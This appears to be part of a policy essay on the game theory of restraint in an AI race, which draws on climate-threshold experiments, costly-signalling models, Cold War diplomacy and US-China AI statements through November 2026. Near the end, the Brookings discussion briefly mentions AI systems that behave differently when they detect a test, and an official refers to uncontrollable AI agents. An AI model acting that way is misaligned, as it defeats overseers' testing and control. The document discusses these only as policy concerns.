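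When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single member gave far less than promised. When the loss could be anything between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anything between 100 and 200 chips, every group failed, and the most any group bought was 107. Every group also failed when both were uncertain.

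Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for how wide the range must be before cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, after the €0.05 it returns, so it is worth buying only if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips (15/0.95). They added three ranges to two of the earlier treatments, for 500 students in total. In the table, pledges and purchases are averages per person.

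| Threshold | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Bought at least as many as pledged | Groups certain of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

Behaviour changed sharply at about the predicted range width. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that had not guaranteed their safety still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, no group bought enough chips to have a good chance of avoiding it, and all ten suffered the loss.

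The pledges barely reflected this. The average pledge stayed close to 15 in every treatment, and was highest in the treatment where players bought the fewest chips. When the threshold was fixed or the range was narrow, players who pledged more also tended to buy more. In the two widest ranges, an individual's pledge had almost no relation to what they bought, with correlations of −0.01 and 0.10. Questionnaire answers suggest this was because players facing a narrow range mainly used their pledges to announce their plans, while players facing a wide one mainly used them to get others to contribute.

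Even with the widest range, players bought some chips, mostly from their cheap supply, though theory predicts they would buy none. Governments might similarly adopt the least costly precautions without an agreement.

Every group in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could make pledges, so the results do not show how much the pledges helped. Together with Tavoni and colleagues' results, they suggest that talk helps when people already have a reason to keep their word. Two governments might coordinate more easily than ten students, since neither has to worry that one member of a large group will let everyone down. But the students knew the exact range of possible thresholds, whereas governments might disagree even about that.

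### Whether a shared risk deters an AI race

Climate catastrophe comes from everyone's combined emissions, but one uncontrolled AI system might be as disastrous as two. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines how this difference changes the game. Two players each decide whether to start a process in which AI systems design more capable successors. Suppose starting it adds 1 to that player's payoff and creates a risk that lowers each player's payoff by r.

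If the risks add up, each player loses 2r when both start. With r at 0.75, a player always gains 1 and loses 0.75 by starting, so both start and end up at −0.5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With r above 1, neither starts, even if it expects the other to. Talk cannot change what the players do in either case.

If a second project adds no risk to the first and r is 1.5, a player that starts gets −0.5 whatever its rival does. A player that holds back gets 0 if its rival also holds back, and −1.5 if its rival starts. This is a stag hunt, and each player will hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. In reality, the second project probably adds some risk, but less than the first. If it added half as much, the game would be a stag hunt for any r between 1 and 2.

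In this stag hunt, a player that intends to start gains nothing from its rival's restraint, so promises of restraint would be believable. That changes if being first brings an advantage over the rival. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a large enough advantage removes the deterrent effect of a shared catastrophe once a race has begun.

Suppose the first state to deploy a very capable system has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which both states lose D. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway gets 80 − 0.2D on average by going first and −0.2D by waiting. Going first is better by 80 however large D is, because the risk of disaster is the same either way. If D is above 400, the state goes first even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the conditions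 in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on a state expecting its rival to deploy anyway. If a state believed its rival would wait as long as it did, waiting would be worth 0, and the state would wait whenever D was above 400. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the first mover's advantage.

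Much of the disagreement is therefore about what each state expects the other to do, and talk might change those expectations. But a promise to wait is hard to rely on if the other side could break it overnight and win everything. Tan's proposed remedies would change the payoffs instead, by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains. Tan also expects smaller disasters not to stop the race, since the prize for winning would remain.

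### Where talk could tip the balance

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces several of these games from one set of formulas. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant mental work. Each state either pauses to make its system safe or races. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state loses C. A safe win gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.

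How much a state gains by racing depends on how well its capabilities predict the winner. When they predict it well, racing while an evenly matched rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas give these values of C for two evenly matched states.

| | Both race whatever the other does | Each pauses if the other does | Both pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
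| **Winner takes all, outcome predictable** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| **Smaller prize (W = 0.7), outcome predictable** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| **Winner takes all, outcome less predictable** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Talk can matter only in the middle column, where the game is a stag hunt. Unlike uncertainty about where the danger begins, uncertainty about who would win makes restraint easier, but it also narrows the range of costs in which talk matters. According to Roussel and colleagues, an earlier model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager likewise suggests that rivals show more restraint when the prize is smaller and are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched.

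Aumann's problem applies to promises even in the middle column. Suppose the winner takes all, the outcome is predictable and C is 3. Each state gets 0.50 if both pause and about −0.03 if both race. A state that plans to race gets 0.33 instead of −0.03 if its rival pauses, so it would also promise to pause. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause.

Talk is less useful when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the winner takes all, the outcome is predictable, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. Both states then race when C is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, so no value of C makes the game a stag hunt. With these settings, this is true whenever the leader's chance of winning is above about 79 per cent. Talk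 is therefore most useful to close rivals, who are also the most tempted to race.

Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and government safety institutes as signs that leaders increasingly see the harm from losing control as high. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts the harm above the levels in the table. The model also assumes that a pause makes the eventual system completely safe and that both states agree on how great the harm would be. A government that doubted either assumption would find restraint less attractive.

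### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage would give a rival good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The state that built the system would also be in danger if it lost control of something able to defeat a great power's armed forces. Even a successful project would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that two well-informed states that care most about survival would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, which makes the race a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

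In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it regards as just as disastrous as losing control. So the United States builds. It would hold back if talk lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build to below 10 per cent.

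Once a layout error in their table is corrected, Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs to a state are 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even highly imperfect checks on an agreement could be good enough.

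That conclusion depends heavily on the value of 0 given to holding back alone. If Katzke and Futerman's premise about military advantage is right, a state that held back alone might lose its independence. If that outcome were worth −90, a state would need to be 92 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race would be almost as deadly as defeat. If a race were worth −80, the required confidence would fall to 56 per cent. Much of the dispute over whether the race is a trust dilemma is about how much worse it would be to lose after holding back than to race.

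Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise to cooperate as a relatively weak commitment, because the credibility a state would lose by breaking it cannot outweigh a threat to the state's survival. They have more confidence in verification, and argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide.

In all of these models, restraint can last without outside enforcement only if each state expects that breaking it alone would lose more from the added danger than it would gain from the lead. For that to hold, the disaster must be severe enough, the prize for winning must be limited, and each state's own project must add noticeably to the danger. Both governments must also believe these things and expect each other to hold back, and talk can affect only those beliefs.

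### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Honest talk about AI could also do harm. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that teams racing to build a powerful AI system may take fewer precautions when they know more about each other's progress.

In a simple case of their model, two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a level of precaution, also between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its precaution. The team with the higher score wins, and the winner's level of precaution is the chance that its system is safe. Each team regards losing as no better than a disaster.

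If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public and one team leads by 0.1, the leader takes fewer precautions. Were it to choose 0.3, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would do so because it has nothing to lose. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must keep its precautions no greater than its lead, so it chooses 0.1 and accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A larger lead allows more precautions, but the average lead is only a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

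Roussel and colleagues expect a similar effect in their own model, with greater uncertainty about who is ahead making a pause easier to sustain. The effect depends on how close the teams are, since news that one team is far ahead would let that team slow down. It also depends on information about progress, and a government could in principle describe a danger without revealing how far its own work has got. In practice, warnings are hard to separate from news of progress, because a government that warns of what a new training method did in its tests also reveals that it has the method.

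## When words reassure a rival and when only costly acts do

Aumann's objection to promises applies to talk of peace in general, because a government that plans to exploit its rival's restraint will say the same things as one that wants both sides to hold back. Two governments that would have kept an agreement may therefore never reach one.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that one of the two main reasons rational states go to war is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the example of two states, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Strongland can expect 70 from fighting and Weakville 10, so both would prefer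 a settlement that gave Weakville between 10 and 30. If Weakville had a secret weapon that made the odds even, it could expect 40 from fighting and would reject those terms. But Weakville would claim to have the weapon whether or not it did, so Strongland can't rely on the claim. If the claim is true and Strongland ignores it, the two will fight.

States exaggerate their readiness to fight in a crisis and play down their ambitions when they want to seem harmless. The resulting doubts can set off the kind of fear-driven arms race that Baliga and Sjöström modelled. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. Offensive realists conclude that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst.

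### How large a gesture must be

Andrew Kydd replied to the offensive realists with a model in which states build trust by taking risks. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model and test it. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, as in a stag hunt. An untrustworthy state would rather exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs to one state are:

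| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Trustworthy state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Untrustworthy state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Untrustworthy state defects** | 2 | 0 |

Kydd defines trust as the probability, t, that a state assigns to its rival being trustworthy. If trustworthy rivals cooperate and others defect, a trustworthy state gets 2t − (1 − t) on average by cooperating and t by defecting. It therefore does better by cooperating only if t is above 1/2. If each state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy, both defect, even if both are trustworthy.

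Now suppose the two states first face a smaller issue, with the same payoffs multiplied by a number s. Each sees the other's choice before they turn to the main issue. Let s be 0.5 and t be 0.2, and suppose each state expects only trustworthy rivals to cooperate on the smaller issue. A trustworthy state that cooperates has a 20 per cent chance of meeting another, in which case it gets 1 on the smaller issue and 2 on the main one. Otherwise it loses 0.5 on the smaller issue and defects on the main one to protect itself. Its average payoff is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. The same calculation gives the other totals.

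| | Cooperate on the smaller issue | Defect on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy state** | **0.2** | 0.1 |
| **Untrustworthy state** | 0.1 | **0.2** |

Trustworthy states do better by cooperating and untrustworthy ones by defecting, so the gesture reveals whether a state is trustworthy. It would fail if the first issue were too small or too large. With s at 0.2, an untrustworthy state gets 0.28 by imitating a trustworthy one and 0.08 by exploiting its rival at once, so it would imitate. With s at 1, a trustworthy state gets 0 by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting, so it wouldn't risk cooperating.

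With these payoffs, a gesture works if s is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), for any t below 1/2.

| Initial trust | Smallest gesture that deters imitation | Largest gesture a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

A peaceful promise is a gesture of size zero, so an untrustworthy state will always make one. But some gesture works at any level of trust above zero, because trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally when a rival exploits them, while only untrustworthy states give up a gain by not exploiting a rival. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first. Very suspicious states have little room for error, though, as the table shows, and a government that misjudged its rival's trust by a few percentage points could easily choose a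 gesture of the wrong size.

Acharya and Ramsay find that talk can't stop fear from spreading. Yoder and Haynes point out that this does not contradict Kydd, because states in Acharya and Ramsay's model can only talk.

To test Kydd's model, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play it as a game for money. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The "smaller" issue ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the size of the main one, so in some games it was the larger. As the model predicts, larger gestures were more informative. Trustworthy players made under 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the smallest size and nearly 85 per cent at the largest. Medium-sized gestures led to the most cooperation on the main issue.

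But trustworthy pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. In the best case, with high initial trust and two issues of equal size, 54 per cent of them cooperated on the main issue, while the model predicts that all would. When initial trust was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent failed to cooperate even after middling gestures. Many players were so pessimistic that they reduced their own expected earnings. With high trust and s at 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 from cooperating first and $0.65 from defecting. Unlike Cai and Wang's subjects, who believed words too readily, these players gave too little weight to acts.

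Reassurance can also go too far. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) analyses a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, in which even aggressive states hold back for fear of provoking a rival. Peaceful cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the share of states that would never arm rises, because an aggressive state then has less to fear from arming. A government should therefore try to convince its rival that it will return restraint, without suggesting that it will hold back whatever the rival does.

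### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his model to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made proposals in 1985 and 1986 that required him to give up little and persuaded few people in Washington. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that required larger Soviet cuts. In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and in December he announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. In Kydd's reading, these acts were persuasive because an expansionist leader would have been unwilling to give up so much.

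President Reagan's change of mind roughly fits this account. In the spring of 1987, after two summits with Gorbachev, he was still uncertain about Soviet aims. A year later he said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era".

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) finds from archival records that the two events that most impressed Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, were the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and a Communist Party conference at which Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Both took place in the spring and summer of 1988, before the cuts in Eastern Europe, so those cuts can't explain why Reagan changed his mind. Reagan also relied on things that cost Gorbachev little. He repeatedly cited his impressions from their four summits, and he was touched when people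 whose names he had privately given Gorbachev were allowed to leave the Soviet Union.

Others drew different conclusions from the same acts. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. American intelligence agencies did not change their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. They attributed Gorbachev's concessions to economic weakness and argued that he wanted a pause to rebuild Soviet power.

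That explanation exposes a gap in the theory. A concession reveals good intentions only if a hostile state would not have made it, and a hostile state that could no longer afford its army might have made the same cuts. Kydd did not offer the case as a test, since his models can produce almost any behaviour given suitable beliefs and preferences. The timing still supports a modest version of his claim, because Reagan liked Gorbachev well before he trusted Soviet intentions and seems to have needed acts as well as conversation.

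### When words can still inform

Several theories of diplomacy explain how a statement might separate honest speakers from dishonest ones even if the speaker does nothing costly first. In each theory, the cost comes later, from how people respond to the statement.

Anne Sartori argued in 2002 that states value a reputation for honesty because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to settle later disputes by talking. Suppose a lie would gain a government 4 today, and being believed is worth 1 in each later dispute. If rivals discover half of all lies, honesty is the better choice only if the government expects more than eight later disputes. The theory therefore requires that rivals often discover lies and that governments care enough about future disputes. The second condition fails in a race whose winner would dominate for good, because the winner would no longer need anyone's trust. Rivals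 must also be willing to stay sceptical after a lie, and Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that they would be.

A statement can also be credible because it antagonises somebody. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) cites a warning from the 1870s, when the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck told Russia that Germany would not let it destroy Austria, which Germany needed for the balance of power. According to a Russian diplomat, Russia then abandoned the idea of war with Austria. Suppose such a warning makes Russia 50 percentage points more likely to leave Austria alone, but loses Germany Russian goodwill worth 3. If Germany values Austria's survival at 10, it gains 5 and loses 3, so it gives the warning. If it values Austria's survival at only 2, it would gain 1 and lose 3, so it keeps quiet. Antagonising the hearer makes a warning credible only if the hearer can hurt the speaker in response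 and an insincere speaker would gain too little to accept that harm.

Speakers don't always use this means of being believed. Trager finds that a determined state may choose not to reveal its resolve even when it could prevent a war by doing so.

Giving something up can be as informative as causing offence. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, considers negotiations in which states trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. A government that offers to give up a disputed island in return for fishing rights shows that it values the fishing rights more than the island, because a government with the opposite priorities would be worse off after the trade. The offer is informative only if the rival could accept it, since otherwise making it risks nothing. Trager thinks that the experience of such bargaining after major wars has shaped what states expect of each other much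 more than the treaties themselves have.

Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that private diplomacy can work when a public threat would fail. A leader may resist a public threat, even one the leader believes, because giving way would look weak at home. A private threat lets the leader give way quietly. It has this advantage only if the leader cares about losing face and both sides keep the secret.

Kristopher Ramsay's 2011 theory is about negotiations that either side can decline. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to an eager government and 5 to a reluctant one. If a government sounds eager, its rival will certainly negotiate, but will extract concessions worth 4. If it sounds reluctant, its rival will negotiate only half the time and extract concessions worth 2. The eager government gets 6 by sounding eager and an average of 4 by sounding reluctant. The reluctant one gets 1 by sounding eager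 and an average of 1.5 by sounding reluctant, so both tell the truth. This works only if there is a real chance that talks won't happen, and if eager and reluctant governments differ in how much they would mind.

A statement that costs a government nothing to make can still be credible if markets make it expensive to break. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes as soon as they expect two countries to cooperate. A leader who promised cooperation and then defected would leave those firms with losses, so a leader who intends to cooperate can be believed just by saying so. An announced limit on AI training might work similarly if investors moved their money elsewhere and couldn't easily move it back. If investors expected the government to break its word, they would leave their money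 where it was, and the announcement would be no evidence that the government meant it.

### What governments' own files show

Scholars of diplomacy long expected public threats to be more believable than private ones, because a leader who backs down in public suffers politically. Katagiri and Min tested this in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), using the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They used more than 18,000 documents: State Department cables reporting private conversations, translations of Soviet and East German public statements, and White House papers. After coding a sample by hand, they trained a statistical model to classify each passage by whether it expressed a Soviet willingness to use force. They also counted 91 hostile military actions reported in the *New York Times*, 81 of which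 were delays or detentions of military convoys and transports.

The table, from their April 2018 draft, shows how much one additional signal increased the number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve. The statements are by senior officials, and the estimates control for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

| Signal | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
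|---|---|---|
| **Hostile action** | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| **Private statement** | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| **Public statement** | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Public statements had no statistically detectable effect. Katagiri and Min's explanation is that these statements are numerous and have to serve several audiences, so officials struggle to pick out the ones meant for them. In October 1961 President Kennedy welcomed an exchange of secret letters with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, partly because the letters could be free of Cold War polemics.

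These results do not show that private statements were more truthful. A cable might also have prompted a White House memo without changing anybody's mind. The documents measure how Americans responded to threats, not to reassurances. A government may take a threat seriously because ignoring it would be dangerous, but it has reason to doubt a reassurance because believing a false one is dangerous.

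Rivals can misread costly public acts as well. During the Middle East war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on high alert to show Moscow its resolve. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to study how governments judged a rival's long-term intentions. Her cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Intelligence services mainly counted weapons and inferred intentions from military strength, which they knew most about. Leaders seldom did this, and instead gave weight to acts that fitted their own theories and to impressions from personal meetings.

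After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon". Some of his cabinet pointed to Hitler's record of broken promises, but Chamberlain changed his mind only after Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The invasion was both a costly act and a betrayal of assurances Hitler had given him personally. Costly acts did not affect every observer in the same way either. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 transformed President Carter's view of Soviet intentions but left that of his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, unchanged.

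Both archival studies find that private communication matters more than costly-signalling theory implies, but they differ on how reliably acts outweigh words. Katagiri and Min find that acts had the largest effect on the White House as a whole, while Yarhi-Milo finds individual leaders who dismissed costly acts and trusted conversation. The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Katagiri and Min counted expressions of concern from week to week in a military crisis, and their average hides disagreements between officials. Yarhi-Milo followed named people over several years and relied partly on the reasons they gave, which may exaggerate how much their own judgement of character mattered.

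Her findings challenge Kydd's model, in which everyone who sees a gesture draws the same conclusion. If she is right, a gesture large enough to convince one official may not convince another who distrusted the rival from the start. Her cases also show that a statement can persuade without being informative, since Chamberlain believed Hitler's false assurances. But all three cases involve Western democracies judging undemocratic governments, so they can't show how Chinese leaders would read American signals.

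### Costly acts in AI policy

An AI policy can reassure a rival only if a government set on winning the race would lose much more by adopting it than a government willing to hold back would. Many policies that look responsible fail this test. Safety research costs money, but a government racing to build superintelligence also wants a system that obeys it, so it might spend just as much.

Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make a signal costly. It can sink costs, by spending resources it cannot recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Kydd's gestures are a third way, in which a state gives up an advantage that only an aggressive state would badly want to keep. The table applies these ideas to four possible policies.

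| Policy | What a government set on winning would lose | Why a rival might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave many advanced chips idle, under inspection** | Time in the race | The government may be short of electricity, or have other chips elsewhere |
| **Let courts or a regulator stop dangerous training** | Control over its own leading projects | It could change the law or exempt military work |
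| **Admit foreign inspectors to data centres** | The ability to race in secret | It may choose which sites they see |
| **Fund more safety research** | Little, since it also wants a controllable system | The money may help it race |

Kydd's model gives a rough idea of how large such a step would have to be. Suppose two governments are considering a two-year halt to the most dangerous work, each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy, and the stakes grow in proportion to the length of the halt. With the payoffs used above, a first halt would need to last between about 10 and 16 months. An untrustworthy government could easily imitate a halt of a few weeks. Real stakes are unlikely to grow so evenly, since a short halt just before a breakthrough could set a government back more than a long one years earlier.

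Inspection can expose a hidden project, and accepting it is also a costly act. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, so inspection seems practical. But even a trustworthy government has secrets to protect from thieves and from its rival. If inspectors could copy its methods, it might refuse inspection even if it wasn't racing to build superintelligence, so the rival would learn little from the refusal.

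Domestic rules have a different advantage: a nervous government can adopt them without first trusting its rival, because their cost depends less on what the rival does. Gorbachev's political reforms, for example, impressed Reagan although they removed no missiles. A law that gave an independent body real power over a country's leading AI laboratories could similarly show that the government took the danger seriously, though the rival would probably wait to see whether the body ever stopped a project the government wanted.

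The restraint must also be the government's own. If a company delays a system because the system is faulty or the company has run out of computing power, its government has given up nothing. A suspicious rival will look for such explanations first, as American intelligence did when it attributed Soviet restraint to economic weakness.

Even a perfectly informative signal would not remove the second of Fearon's two causes of war, that a state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem, more than misrepresentation, creates a risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Suppose Strongland and Weakville are evenly matched today and could fight over a prize worth 100. War would cost Weakville 10, so it can expect 40 from fighting. Once Strongland has superintelligence, Weakville's chance of winning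 falls to 5 per cent, and fighting is no longer worth the cost. Strongland may sincerely promise to leave Weakville 40 afterwards, and Weakville may know that the promise is sincere. But nothing would stop Strongland, or its next leader, from changing its mind, so Weakville still has a reason to attack first.

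## What the United States and China have said about losing control of AI

Since 2023, American and Chinese leaders have agreed in several statements that people should stay in control of AI. Most of these statements promise more talks, but few name anything that either government will do or stop doing. The two governments have also sometimes described the same agreement differently.

### Statements before 2026

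Xi's usual phrase dates from October 2023, when he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that urged developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Two weeks later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but accepted no limits on their own work.

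In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met privately in Geneva for talks solely about AI. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

President Joe Biden and Xi were more specific in Lima that November, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has less to do with losing control by accident, because a government would hand that decision to AI deliberately.

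The Trump administration took a different tone. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

### A dialogue that began inside trade talks

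Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In early September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was about to negotiate with China about AI, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

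He did so in New York on 20 September, during trade talks with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part. The official Chinese report, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives AI one sentence at the end and does not describe what the delegations discussed. Four days later a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

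Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent's main aim that weekend was to create a channel for defusing serious AI incidents. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but now the officials handling AI were also bargaining over tariffs. Either side could therefore trade a concession on AI for something unrelated to safety.

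Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He asked for AI to stay under human control and told Trump that the two countries could compete but could cooperate even more. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

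That statement was about the speaker's own intentions, and a rival hoping for restraint would not welcome it. Xi mainly asked for joint action, so Trump learned little from his remarks about what China would do by itself.

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

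### Two texts of one agreement

Late on 25 September the White House listed the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, both of which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
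|---|---|---|
| **Name of the forum** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

In substance, both governments agree to talk again and set up a channel. Neither passage mentions loss of control or commits a government to slow down, test or stop anything. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

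The American and Chinese statements differ most visibly in what they call AI. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". But the State Council kept the ordinary term, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

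Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Bessent came closer to the subject of losing control when he said that future discussions could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. This was a possible agenda, so either government could still drop the topic.

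Sources disagree about which session was the first. The Express Tribune gave that label to the talks due in November, but China's commerce ministry had already applied it to the September session. Both governments' texts refer to a "next exchange", which fits the ministry's count.

### Expectations for November

On 6 October the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a discussion of what the dialogue might achieve. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules until later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggested technical exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control and how to test systems that behave differently when they detect a test. He also wanted the two sides to discuss how to build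 closed environments that can contain advanced models.

According to China Daily's account of the event, Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to restraint. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubted that arms control was a suitable model. He thought the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that arms control negotiations would need.

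Bessent adopted part of this technical agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported. The dialogue would also help prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each country would have a direct way to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

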